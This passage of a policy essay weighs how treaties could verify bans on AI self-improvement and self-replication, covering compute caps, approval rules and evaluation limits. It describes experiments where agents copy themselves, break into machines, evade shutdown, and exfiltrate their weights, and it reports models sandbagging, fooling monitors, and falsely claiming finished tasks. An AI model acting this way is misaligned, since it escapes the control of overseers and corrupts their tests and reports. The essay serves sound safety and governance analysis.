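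Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, draws the boundary differently, between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron tools to make iron. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor autonomously. The essay supports laws that keep people in real control of AI development but opposes banning AI as an input to it, partly because companies rely on AI to monitor their agents and do safety research.

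Strong recursion is close to what the Beijing scientists wanted to forbid. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's review of the evidence, found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. A ban on strong recursion alone would therefore not require the laboratories to give up anything today, which makes it easier to agree on. But it would not limit the present speed-up. The essay concedes that weak recursion could make frontier capabilities rise faster than ever over the coming year and increase the risks significantly. Governments that worry mainly about speed would need a different rule.

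### Banning an ability

The most literal way to implement either text is to ban systems that have the ability. Companies have already tried to define that ability for their own purposes.

OpenAI's 2023 safety framework described the risk as an AI that "improves itself" and so becomes capable of further improvements, as Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* recounts. The April 2025 version set two levels. A model would count as "High" if it helped every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant would, compared with 2024. It would count as "Critical" if it amounted to a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months running it produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024.

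Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also has two levels. A model reaches one if it speeds up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and the other if it can replace any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. The company sees the danger mainly as misuse. In a passage quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), it worries that such models could lead to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation" of other powerful models.

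Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company will consider its threshold met if a model could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of progress undergoes a sustained doubling. The second condition is in effect a speed limit. Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company should then make a strong argument that its models will not enable or cause a catastrophe, and it promises to delay development only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

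OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that company frameworks like these could become widely mandated standards, with auditors, governments or international bodies involved (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*). If that happens, negotiators would have to choose between quite different thresholds. The doubling METR estimated puts Anthropic at its own speed threshold but far below OpenAI's fivefold one.

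To enforce a ban on an ability, inspectors would need to test every capable model a laboratory has, including those it never sells, with safety refusals turned off and using the best available scaffold. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and that these models caused the acceleration METR measured. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to them.

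The ability is also hard to separate from ordinary usefulness. Writing training code, running experiments and reading the results take much the same skills that AI companies sell to software firms, so a strict ban would cover a large part of the commercial market. A looser ban that applied only once a model could replace a whole research staff would come late. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, and that objection looks stronger now.

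Nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists, so a developer could also break a ban on an ability before finding out that the model has it. Pachocki says it is getting harder to determine exactly how capable a model is. Ability is probably more useful as a warning that brings in more inspectors than as something a treaty bans.

### Requiring a human decision at named steps

A treaty could list the steps that require a person's decision instead of forbidding an ability. A reasonable list would include starting a training run above a certain size, replacing the model that does the research with its successor, editing the scaffold of any agent that can access its own weights, and putting weights on new machines. The overnight loop would then be legal, but a person would have to review its output before it became the new research model.

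This is much easier to inspect than an ability. For each step, the inspector would want to know who approved it, what that person had seen, how long they took and how often they refuse. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* suggests financial regulation as a model, since it has long required firms to name supervisors for the automated systems they deploy. Naming a supervisor gives that person something to lose, which a general promise of "human oversight" does not.

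Approval could become a formality. Someone who approves 500 changes in an eight-hour day spends less than a minute on each. A refusal rate near zero could mean that the proposals are excellent or that nobody reads them, and an inspector couldn't tell which from the records alone. Inspectors could plant flawed proposals in the approval queue and count how many get through, much as airport security software sometimes shows screeners images of bags with fake weapons to check that they are paying attention. The treaty could also limit how many decisions one person may make in a day, though this would slow the laboratory down and give it a reason to leave.

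Approval at the start also does little if nobody monitors what happens afterwards. OpenAI set up the test in which its agents attacked outside systems in July, but according to the National Law Review, the company didn't detect the activity until one of the targets began tracking the attack.

### Limiting how fast AI speeds up progress

A speed limit targets what worries people most, and Anthropic has the most detailed definition of one. Its doubling test has two parts. First, the company must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained without such help over at least three model generations. Second, it must be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff, more chips or general productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

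Anthropic had to clarify this definition in April after readers questioned the wording, and the clarification matters. "Double the rate" means making two years of baseline progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a ninefold gain in "effective" compute. Two such years in one would be

9 × 9 = 81.

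If the chip supply still grows only threefold, algorithmic progress has to provide the remaining factor of 27, which normally takes three years.

The research staff would need an even larger boost. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that finding better algorithms depends about equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. In that simple model, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises the figure to around ten because easy ideas run out sooner when everyone works faster, and she calls the estimate very uncertain. If a treaty set the limit at "twofold acceleration" without specifying what accelerates, a laboratory could therefore reach it very early or only at something like tenfold productivity.

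An inspector enforcing the limit would need benchmark results for released and unreleased models, a record of computing power and staff, and a defensible baseline. METR had much of this at Anthropic and still estimated the true figure at anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to Infobae. A twofold limit falls in the middle of that range. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the gain, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's comparison with its fastest sustained stretch is meant to deal with a slow baseline, but choosing that stretch also takes judgement.

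The attribution part of the threshold is harder to check. *Iron Makes Iron* objects that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not growth in inference, which laboratories have expanded enormously and use for coding, experiment design and data generation. A workforce of AI agents is both automation and a use of compute. Anthropic's definition counts automation towards the threshold and excludes compute, so a developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could describe its agents as compute.

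An inspector who relied on released models would also always measure the speed-up late. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the safety documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. The figure in the documentation for a later model, Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR reached 1.9 because it counted newer, unreleased models.

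METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after that date.

The developer also decides whether it has met its own definition. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition, while Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from the same definition that the company already had. Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, its policy requires outside review of a risk report if the public version leaves out important information. The rules for those reviewers are good. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, they see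 a nearly unredacted report, and they publish their comments. But Anthropic's own officers and trustees decide whether the review is due. A treaty could keep the reviewers and let someone outside the company make that decision.

### Limiting the share of research that AI leads

Governments could instead use Epoch AI's automation scale to limit how much of a laboratory's research AI may "lead", or to ban fully autonomous work. By Anthropic's figures, a ban on fully autonomous work would have affected none of its research in August, while a ban on work that AI "leads" would have stopped about a quarter of it.

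Such a limit is close to the ordinary meaning of autonomy, and it would apply however fast a laboratory was moving. But the share depends on the list of tasks used to calculate it. A company could lower AI's share by splitting one human task into ten. Choosing which experiments to run might be one task among more than sixty, although a system that controlled that choice would matter more than one that did a dozen minor tasks. If total research grows tenfold and the human share stays the same, the amount of work that AI leads also grows tenfold.

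An inspector would need the task list, the logs behind the ratings and some way to rate a sample independently. That information is not available now. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how far improvements trace back to AI's ideas. Staff surveys are a poor substitute. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic's survey offered little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing its small sample and its coarse questions and their framing.

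### Capping the computing power for unattended training

A cap on unattended training would limit how many FLOP a training job may use before a person must review the results and decide whether to continue. The student's job falls well below any sensible cap. The overnight loop might exceed it, depending on its size, and a long run at a large laboratory would have to stop for a decision. To check compliance, an inspector would need the cluster's job scheduler records, the number of chips involved and the times of the human decisions.

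Counting FLOP is far easier than judging ability or speed, and I would expect negotiators to find the idea attractive for that reason.

The cap would miss the agent that rewrites its scaffold, because that takes inference and no training. A developer could split a large run into many small jobs that each stay under the limit, so the limit would have to apply to the combined total of jobs that build on one another's results. A developer could also get around the cap by having someone press "continue" every few hours, which brings back the problem of approval as a formality.

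The cap would also become looser every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient annually, a fixed cap allows nine times as much useful training after two years. In Anthropic's example of accelerated progress, it would allow 27 times as much after one year. Negotiators would have to let a technical body lower the cap without reopening the treaty.

These rules work better together than alone. Required decisions and a compute cap produce records that inspectors can check against each other, so a treaty could use these two rules as its actual prohibitions. Test results, speed and the share of AI-led research are too uncertain to prove a violation, but a rise in any of them would be a fair reason to send inspectors or lower the cap.

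### Whether the line should name superintelligence instead

Some campaigners think the danger lies in superintelligence itself, so a red line should name that rather than autonomous self-improvement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support for it. A developer might build superintelligence through bigger training runs and human ingenuity, with a person approving every step, and never break a rule against autonomous self-improvement. Superintelligence is also easier to explain to voters than the difference between approval and assistance.

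Supporters of a limit on self-improvement could reply that self-improvement is the precursor to superintelligence, so their limit would apply earlier. Pachocki's expectations fit that order, since he thinks the current pace of progress will lead to RSI. The time between the two might be short. Cotra writes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive reading of the trend implies superintelligence within a year, although she does not treat this as a firm forecast.

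The reply is convincing about timing and weaker about coverage, because self-improvement is a likely route to superintelligence but not the only one. A ban on superintelligence is also hard to verify, since inspectors cannot test for it before it exists and a positive test would come too late. Its supporters would have to pick earlier signs to check, most obviously the size of training runs and how much of the research AI is doing. A treaty could name superintelligence as the outcome it is meant to prevent and still have inspectors check approvals and computing power.

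## Testing models for the forbidden abilities

A ban on an ability would depend entirely on tests of what models can do. Under a treaty that bans no ability outright, such tests would still help inspectors decide where to look.

### What a compliance test involves

Evaluators put a model in a scaffold (software that lets it use tools), set it a task such as starting a copy of itself on another machine, and count how often it succeeds. To use this as a compliance test, governments would also have to agree in advance on the score at which a state would be held accountable. The state whose model is being tested wants a low score.

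*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three difficulties when one country tests another's models. The evaluators must be sure they are testing the right model, the procedure must be secure for both sides, and the tests must work.

A laboratory could cheat by handing over a weaker version of the model it actually uses. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart propose running the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. It would hide the inspectors' questions from the laboratory and the laboratory's weights from the inspectors. Checking that the same weights run in daily use would expose a substitution. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.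 They added that physical access to a data centre can often make up for missing technology.

Inspectors would also need a version of the model without safety refusals, or permission to fine-tune the model to bring out the forbidden ability. Either way, the laboratory would be giving outsiders the most dangerous form of its product.

### Copying with the login supplied

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed to be the first to show AI systems replicating from start to finish. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of Meta's Llama3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which both have open weights. The researchers avoided closed models because a copy that relied on a company's servers would stop when the company switched those servers off.

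Researchers gave Qwen and Llama models a scaffold that let them run commands on a computer, told each model to start a running copy of itself on the same machine, and did not intervene. A trial succeeded if a separate copy of both the model and the scaffold was running at the end. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five of ten, and neither ever refused.

Each system started in a folder that held its own weights, its scaffold and the scripts for launching the model, on hardware with room for two copies. It didn't have to obtain its weights, get into another computer, pay for anything or hide. Pan and colleagues left resource acquisition to later work. Even with this help, Llama sometimes did not account for the fact that a copy needs a running model behind it, and once started a dummy server instead of a model.

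The paper also describes a system that avoided shutdown by copying itself. The researchers had inserted code that detected the shutdown signal and instructed the system to replicate. This shows that a person could build such a system, but it did not test whether a model would do it unprompted.

The same group made the task harder in March 2025. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 models ten times each. The copy now had to run in a separate container, an isolated virtual computer behind a login, and the researchers had left some necessary software off the list of requirements. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. The best, Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-32B, each succeeded seven times, and Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times. The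 prompt contained the login credentials, and the weights and launch scripts were again in place.

The correlation between a system's success rate at replication and its model's score on LiveBench, a public benchmark of general skills, was 0.69, and no model scoring below about 39 replicated. That would make replication hard to restrict on its own, because it mostly requires ordinary skills, such as using a command line and recovering from errors.

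OpenAI and Google had recently given much stronger models their lowest risk rating for replication. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies' scaffolds failed to draw out what the models could do. But the tasks also differed, since by the Fudan group's own comparison, OpenAI's tests involved a Bitcoin wallet and Google DeepMind's involved a commercial cloud platform. So the low ratings and the Fudan successes can both be accurate.

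### Copying that starts with a break-in

The newest of these experiments no longer gave agents the login details. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research put agents on one machine and told them to break into another, find its credentials and install a complete working model there. They tested open models on copying their own weights. Claude and GPT models cannot access their own weights, so those agents copied the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B.

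| Model | Successes, refusals excluded | Successes, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
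| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so counting refusals as failures cuts its score from 33% to 15%. The higher figure is the right one for a rule about what a system can do, because rewording the request often got around the refusals.

In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on one machine, and it copied itself to three more machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy attacked the next machine without human help.

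The targets were deliberately easy. Each had one simple flaw, none of the defences a real company would have, and credentials where an intruder could find them. The prompt named the machine to attack. Each target also had enough graphics processors to run the model, which few servers on the internet do. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers of that kind, which they didn't test. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can get into a real company's systems, but the experiment doesn't show how often such a break-in would produce a working copy of the model.

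### The British tests

*RepliBench*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, separately tests four parts of replication: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running out of human reach. Its 20 evaluations, mostly run against simulated services, include opening a cloud account and fooling an identity check with a made-up document.

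The best of the first seven models tested solved 15 of the 20 task families, and nine when the institute used only their hardest variants. The institute counted a family as solved if the model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This is a low standard, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts meets it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, shows rapid improvement on 11 of the evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did better at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, than at installing copies and keeping them running.

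The institute nevertheless judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. A system would have to get through every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. With a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four in only about 13% of attempts (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The judgement covers models released up to October 2025, so it predates the models that did best in the break-in experiment.

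The institute argues that a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate, while a model that can do them might still fail to replicate. The first inference holds only for the routes to replication that the tests cover. In 2025 every model failed the identity check, which would have kept it out of ordinary banking, but an agent that breaks into someone else's server doesn't need a bank account.

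### What score would count as crossing the line

Suppose a treaty set ten trials and treated zero successes as compliance, a result that 21 of the 32 systems in Fudan's second study achieved. If a system's true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, it fails all ten with probability

(1 − *p*)¹⁰.

The chance that a model passes the inspection falls to 5% only when *p*, its true success rate, reaches about 26%. A system that could copy itself one time in five would therefore pass fairly often. GPT-5's 47 straight failures are better evidence, but they are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 6%.

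Whether a 6% success rate is dangerous depends on how many attempts a system gets. It will probably fail on a single attempt, but it has a 95% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts. In the break-in experiment, each replication took between 30 and 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At that rate, an agent that tried once an hour for ten days would average about 14 new copies, if it could find 240 targets as weak as the ones in the experiment.

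Negotiators would therefore have to choose the threshold together with assumptions about targets and detection. A more principled line than any fixed percentage would be the point at which a copy is expected to produce at least one more before somebody shuts it down, because the number of copies grows above that point and an outbreak tends to die out below it. Inspectors could estimate the success rate in a laboratory, but would mostly have to guess the number of available targets.

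### Whether published models already meet the Beijing wording

The Beijing scientists wanted no AI system to be "able to" copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In the Fudan and Palisade experiments, a researcher gave the order, so a person had approved each copy, but nothing in the systems required that approval. The models would have obeyed the same order from a thief, and Pan and colleagues note that instructions hidden in a web page might also trigger copying.

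Whether the models had human assistance is less clear. The Fudan group supplied credentials and scripts, which looks like help. In the Palisade experiment, people prepared the machines and named the target, but the agents found the way in themselves. If "AI system" means the model together with its surroundings, published models meet the description in some configurations, such as a machine with stored logins to other well-equipped machines. If it means the model alone, several already have the skill. The Fudan results suggest that models released as early as June 2024, three months after the scientists met in Beijing, could copy themselves.

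A literal ban on a model's ability to copy itself would thus outlaw models that anyone can already download. Negotiators could instead ban a harder ability, such as copying onto defended machines and staying there, or ban the act of unauthorised copying rather than the ability. None of these replication tests measured whether a system can improve itself, which is the other half of the Beijing clause.

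Companies have meanwhile been moving away from using replication to trigger their own safeguards. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic removed it in stages, between 2024 and 2026, from the thresholds for its ASL-3 protections, a stricter tier of security, and that OpenAI's revised framework no longer makes releases depend on it. Inspectors therefore could not assume that a company had already run the tests they needed.

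Being able to copy itself also doesn't mean that a system will try. By the end of 2025, the UK institute had seen no model attempt replication spontaneously, but other researchers have induced related behaviour. In an experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus took the chance to move its own weights out in 35–80% of trials after fine-tuning on documents that said it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Tests can easily miss an inclination that appears only in particular circumstances, which is a problem for the 2025 Shanghai dialogue's proposal to define red lines partly by what systems are inclined to do.

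### Testing for the ability to do AI research

Research ability is harder to score than self-replication, where the copy either runs or doesn't. Benchmarks like CORE-Bench avoid this problem by using tasks with known answers. The alternative is to send AI-written papers to peer review, but the verdict then depends heavily on who reviews the paper and how tired they are.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, the UK institute and several other organisations, describes a way round this called a shadow evaluation. The researchers give an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper, and the paper's original authors grade the result. The first trial used two submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave frontier agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents did all the engineering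 without human help, but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

This fits what the laboratories report about their own agents, but the evidence is limited because it comes from two papers. The graders were well qualified but not neutral, since they had already answered the question their own way and might undervalue a different approach. An agent that fails to answer a question in six days might also do better with three months, as a doctoral student would.

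Given this result, a treaty inspector who tested only engineering would conclude that a model could do successor research, even though tests of choosing and pursuing ideas would indicate that it couldn't. Models are improving fast at engineering. On the UK institute's own software tasks that take a person at least an hour, their success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025.

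Shadow evaluations would also be awkward to use for inspections. Each one needs a new, unpublished paper, because later models may train on the published version. The graders would have to keep the paper secret. If a rival government's researchers wrote the paper, the state being tested would probably contest the grade.

Self-modification would need its own test. Inspectors could give a model its scaffold and some computing power, without telling it how to modify itself, and then measure whether the modified system does better on tasks it has never seen. This would produce a numerical score, which is easier to defend than a grade.

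### Why failing a test proves little

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper one, because a failure may only mean that the evaluators didn't get the model to succeed. In the paper's best example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in the original benchmark. Other researchers then gave the model a new scaffold, without changing its weights, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

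The UK institute also found this kind of effect on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, where in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with the strongest model using a minimal scaffold. More training or a few examples in the prompt can have similar effects. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had already warned that models sometimes have capabilities researchers haven't noticed, and called evaluation necessary but "not sufficient".

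Barnett and Thiergart, who were both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), allow one exception. A test could in principle be reassuring about the risk of people misusing a model if the evaluators are better than any attacker at bringing out its abilities. Treaty inspectors would rarely meet that condition, because the engineers who built the model know it far better and, in a dispute between states, work for the other side.

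Evaluators hope to compensate by testing for precursors, easier skills that should appear before the dangerous one. The Claude results partly support this approach. Opus 4.5 broke into the target in every run where it did not refuse, and in most of them it copied the weights across, but it usually failed to get the new copy to answer requests. This would have given an evaluator a clear warning, but only three months before Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs. An inspector who tested once a year could have missed the warning.

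### Models that recognise a test

These tests assume that the model is trying. While running RepliBench, the UK institute saw models claim to have finished tasks they had not started, skip steps that seemed ethically dubious, and refuse to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation. Developers would want some of this behaviour in ordinary use, but in a test it lowers the score for reasons unrelated to ability.

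Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, would be worse. The UK AI Security Institute found that models can do it when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. To see whether they do it unprompted, the institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own past tests. It found no model reasoning about underperforming, though a few had noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The search relied on what models wrote down, so it would have missed a model that underperformed without writing about it.

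The institute's detection methods worked reasonably well on small models. Accuracy fell on a larger model doing a complex task, partly because intentional failure looks much like an honest mistake. Evaluators can also fine-tune a model on correct solutions so that it no longer holds back, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only where people have solutions to train on, so it wouldn't bring out an ability that no human has.

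Under a treaty, the developer itself might hide the ability. The institute found sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, harder to detect in models trained to imitate weaker ones than in models simply told to underperform, and a state that wanted a low score would have the means to do such training. A low score from an untrusted laboratory is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. A high score is still strong evidence that it has the ability, because no model can fake a working copy of itself on a machine that the inspectors control.

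### Unexplained gains as a reason to inspect

Changes in scores over time might be more informative than a single score. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators test models regularly under an agreement that restricts both computing power and research. Abilities should barely rise under these restrictions, so a clear rise would suggest that one of them was failing. Scher, also of MIRI, works from a draft treaty that would halt the development of superintelligence, but the method would also suit a milder agreement that includes a forecast of how fast abilities should grow.

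Testing a model's abilities requires much less access than inspecting its code. Evaluators could test each model before release and compare it with its predecessors, which would help where governments won't let anyone into their laboratories. Testing cannot help when a project is entirely secret, because evaluators would have no model to test. A state could also keep its best model for its own use and submit an older one.

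The evaluators would first have to rule out innocent explanations. A model may do better because it has a better scaffold, because the test questions leaked into its training data, or because the laboratory bought better practice tasks that the treaty allows. Some of these are easy to check. If inspectors put last year's model in this year's scaffold and its score rises as much as the new model's, the scaffold explains the gain. If only the new model improves on questions that nobody outside the inspectorate has seen, the change came from its training, which is where a prohibited algorithm would show up.

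Predicting the normal rate of improvement is harder. Scher concedes that the field has no strong basis for predicting how a given amount of computing power and research will affect a model's abilities, and that it lacks tests that stay reliable when models can recognise them. He concludes that a measured gain can only show that further investigation is needed. A treaty could therefore require a state to account for any unexplained gain above an agreed size within a few weeks, using training records, and give inspectors the right to visit if the explanation did not hold up.

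The size of that margin would be contentious. If it were small, ordinary progress would set off inspections so often that governments would soon stop taking them seriously. If it were large enough to avoid that, a laboratory could still exceed it gradually through a series of smaller improvements, so inspectors would also have to measure the total gain since the agreement began.

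## How much computing power self-improvement needs

A limit on computing power restrains only the kinds of self-improvement that use a lot of it. To make a better model, a person or an agent usually starts by running small experiments to find a promising idea. The laboratory then checks that the idea still helps in larger models and, if it does, trains a successor that uses it. When agents do the research, the laboratory also needs chips to run them throughout. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold can skip both the large-scale check and the training run.

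### Finding an idea in small experiments

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computing power used to develop 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from text. All 36 were used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, whether or not the papers that introduced them were well known. Because both companies had built on their own earlier models, Barnett also examined LLaMA 1, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2. He chose these models because they were the best open ones when they came out and their developers had described the training in detail.

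For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP used to train all its researchers' models, including comparison runs without the new technique, and the combined speed of their chips. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 2017. Its inventors used one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

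Half of the 36 innovations took less than 10²¹ FLOP, roughly what OpenAI needed to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett calculates that either a cap at GPT-2's training compute or a cap of eight H100s would have blocked only about half of the innovations. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

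A treaty that capped both FLOP and hardware would have blocked more of the 36 innovations than either cap alone, because the two caps would not have blocked the same ones. Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could test them without training a whole model. But some of these techniques spread a model over many chips and needed many chips to test, in one case hardware equal to about 480 H100s. Of the 18 innovations that used less than 10²¹ FLOP, at least six needed more than eight H100-equivalents. The hardware figures are less complete than the FLOP figures because the papers gave enough detail about hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations.

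The work is taking more computing power and more money. FLOP use grew about 2.5-fold a year and hardware capacity about 2.1-fold, excluding innovations that needed almost no FLOP. Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more money as well as buying better chips. All eight innovations from 2024 took more than 10²¹ FLOP, and seven took over 60 times that. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. Barnett's "half" covers a decade of research, and a cap at the same level would probably block a larger share of new work.

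The estimates could be too low or too high. They leave out failed experiments, follow-up tests, work at closed laboratories and everything after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. But most of these researchers had no reason to limit their computing use, and under a cap they would run smaller tests and stop unpromising ones sooner. Barnett therefore treats his totals as a lower bound on what researchers used, but not on what they needed.

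### What eight chips can do

An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so eight of them would finish 10²¹ FLOP in

10²¹ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 125,000 seconds, or about 35 hours.

Chips rarely reach that speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. At 35% utilisation, a plausible figure for real training, the job would take 99 hours, about four days. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, it would cost around $2,400. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so the job would use about 1,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an average American household uses in a month.

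The table applies the same arithmetic to other work. The figures for the two training runs are based on chip-hours from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which gives 2.788 million for DeepSeek-V3 and 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The FLOP totals for both runs assume 35% utilisation.

| Work | FLOP | Eight H100s at full speed | Eight H100s at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments in the Transformer paper (2017) | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 83 minutes | 4 hours |
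| The eight-chip example | 10²¹ | 35 hours | 4 days |
| Multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek innovation (2024) | 1.6 × 10²³ | 226 days | 1.8 years |
| Barnett's projected median innovation in 2028 | 10²⁴ | 4 years | 11 years |
| DeepSeek-V3, final training run | about 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 14 years | 40 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B, final training run | about 4 × 10²⁵ | 154 years | 440 years |

The Llama run used about 39,000 times as many FLOP as the four-day job on eight chips and, on the same assumptions about power, about 39,000 times as much electricity. That comes to 39 gigawatt-hours before cooling, or what about 3,700 American homes use in a year. Barnett puts frontier runs in 2025 at up to 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors who can find runs of that size might have no chance of finding the eight-chip job.

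But the four days cover only the successful experiment. If nine ideas fail for each one that works, the search takes 40 days. That would slow a small project down without making it easier to detect.

### Confirming the idea at scale

An idea that helps a small model may help a large one far more, or not at all. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency that a well-known estimate attributes to better algorithms between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed innovations one at a time from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the Transformer itself, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, while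 multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7.

The researchers then trained models of different sizes and compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to the compute that developers used in 2023, it was 352-fold. The "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data, which also depends on scale, added a factor of 3.7. Everything else they included added a factor of about 2.6, for a total of around 3,360. In logarithmic terms, the two innovations that depend on scale account for 88% of the total.

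That is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and Llama 3.1 has 405 billion. The experiments also left out improvements in data and all advances since 2023.

Barnett's and Gundlach's results are more compatible than they first appear. The Transformer is among the innovations in Barnett's catalogue that took the least computing power to develop, and it is the most valuable in Gundlach's. Its inventors used less computation than eight H100s can do in an hour and a half, but the largest gains went to companies that could train at a scale a thousand times greater. A small covert project could make a similar discovery and get only a small part of the benefit.

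It might also fail to recognise a major innovation it had found. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such innovations can look modest in small tests. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mostly on small models where memory was not a major concern, and its value became clear only as models grew. By contrast, layer normalisation, which makes training more stable, helped at every size.

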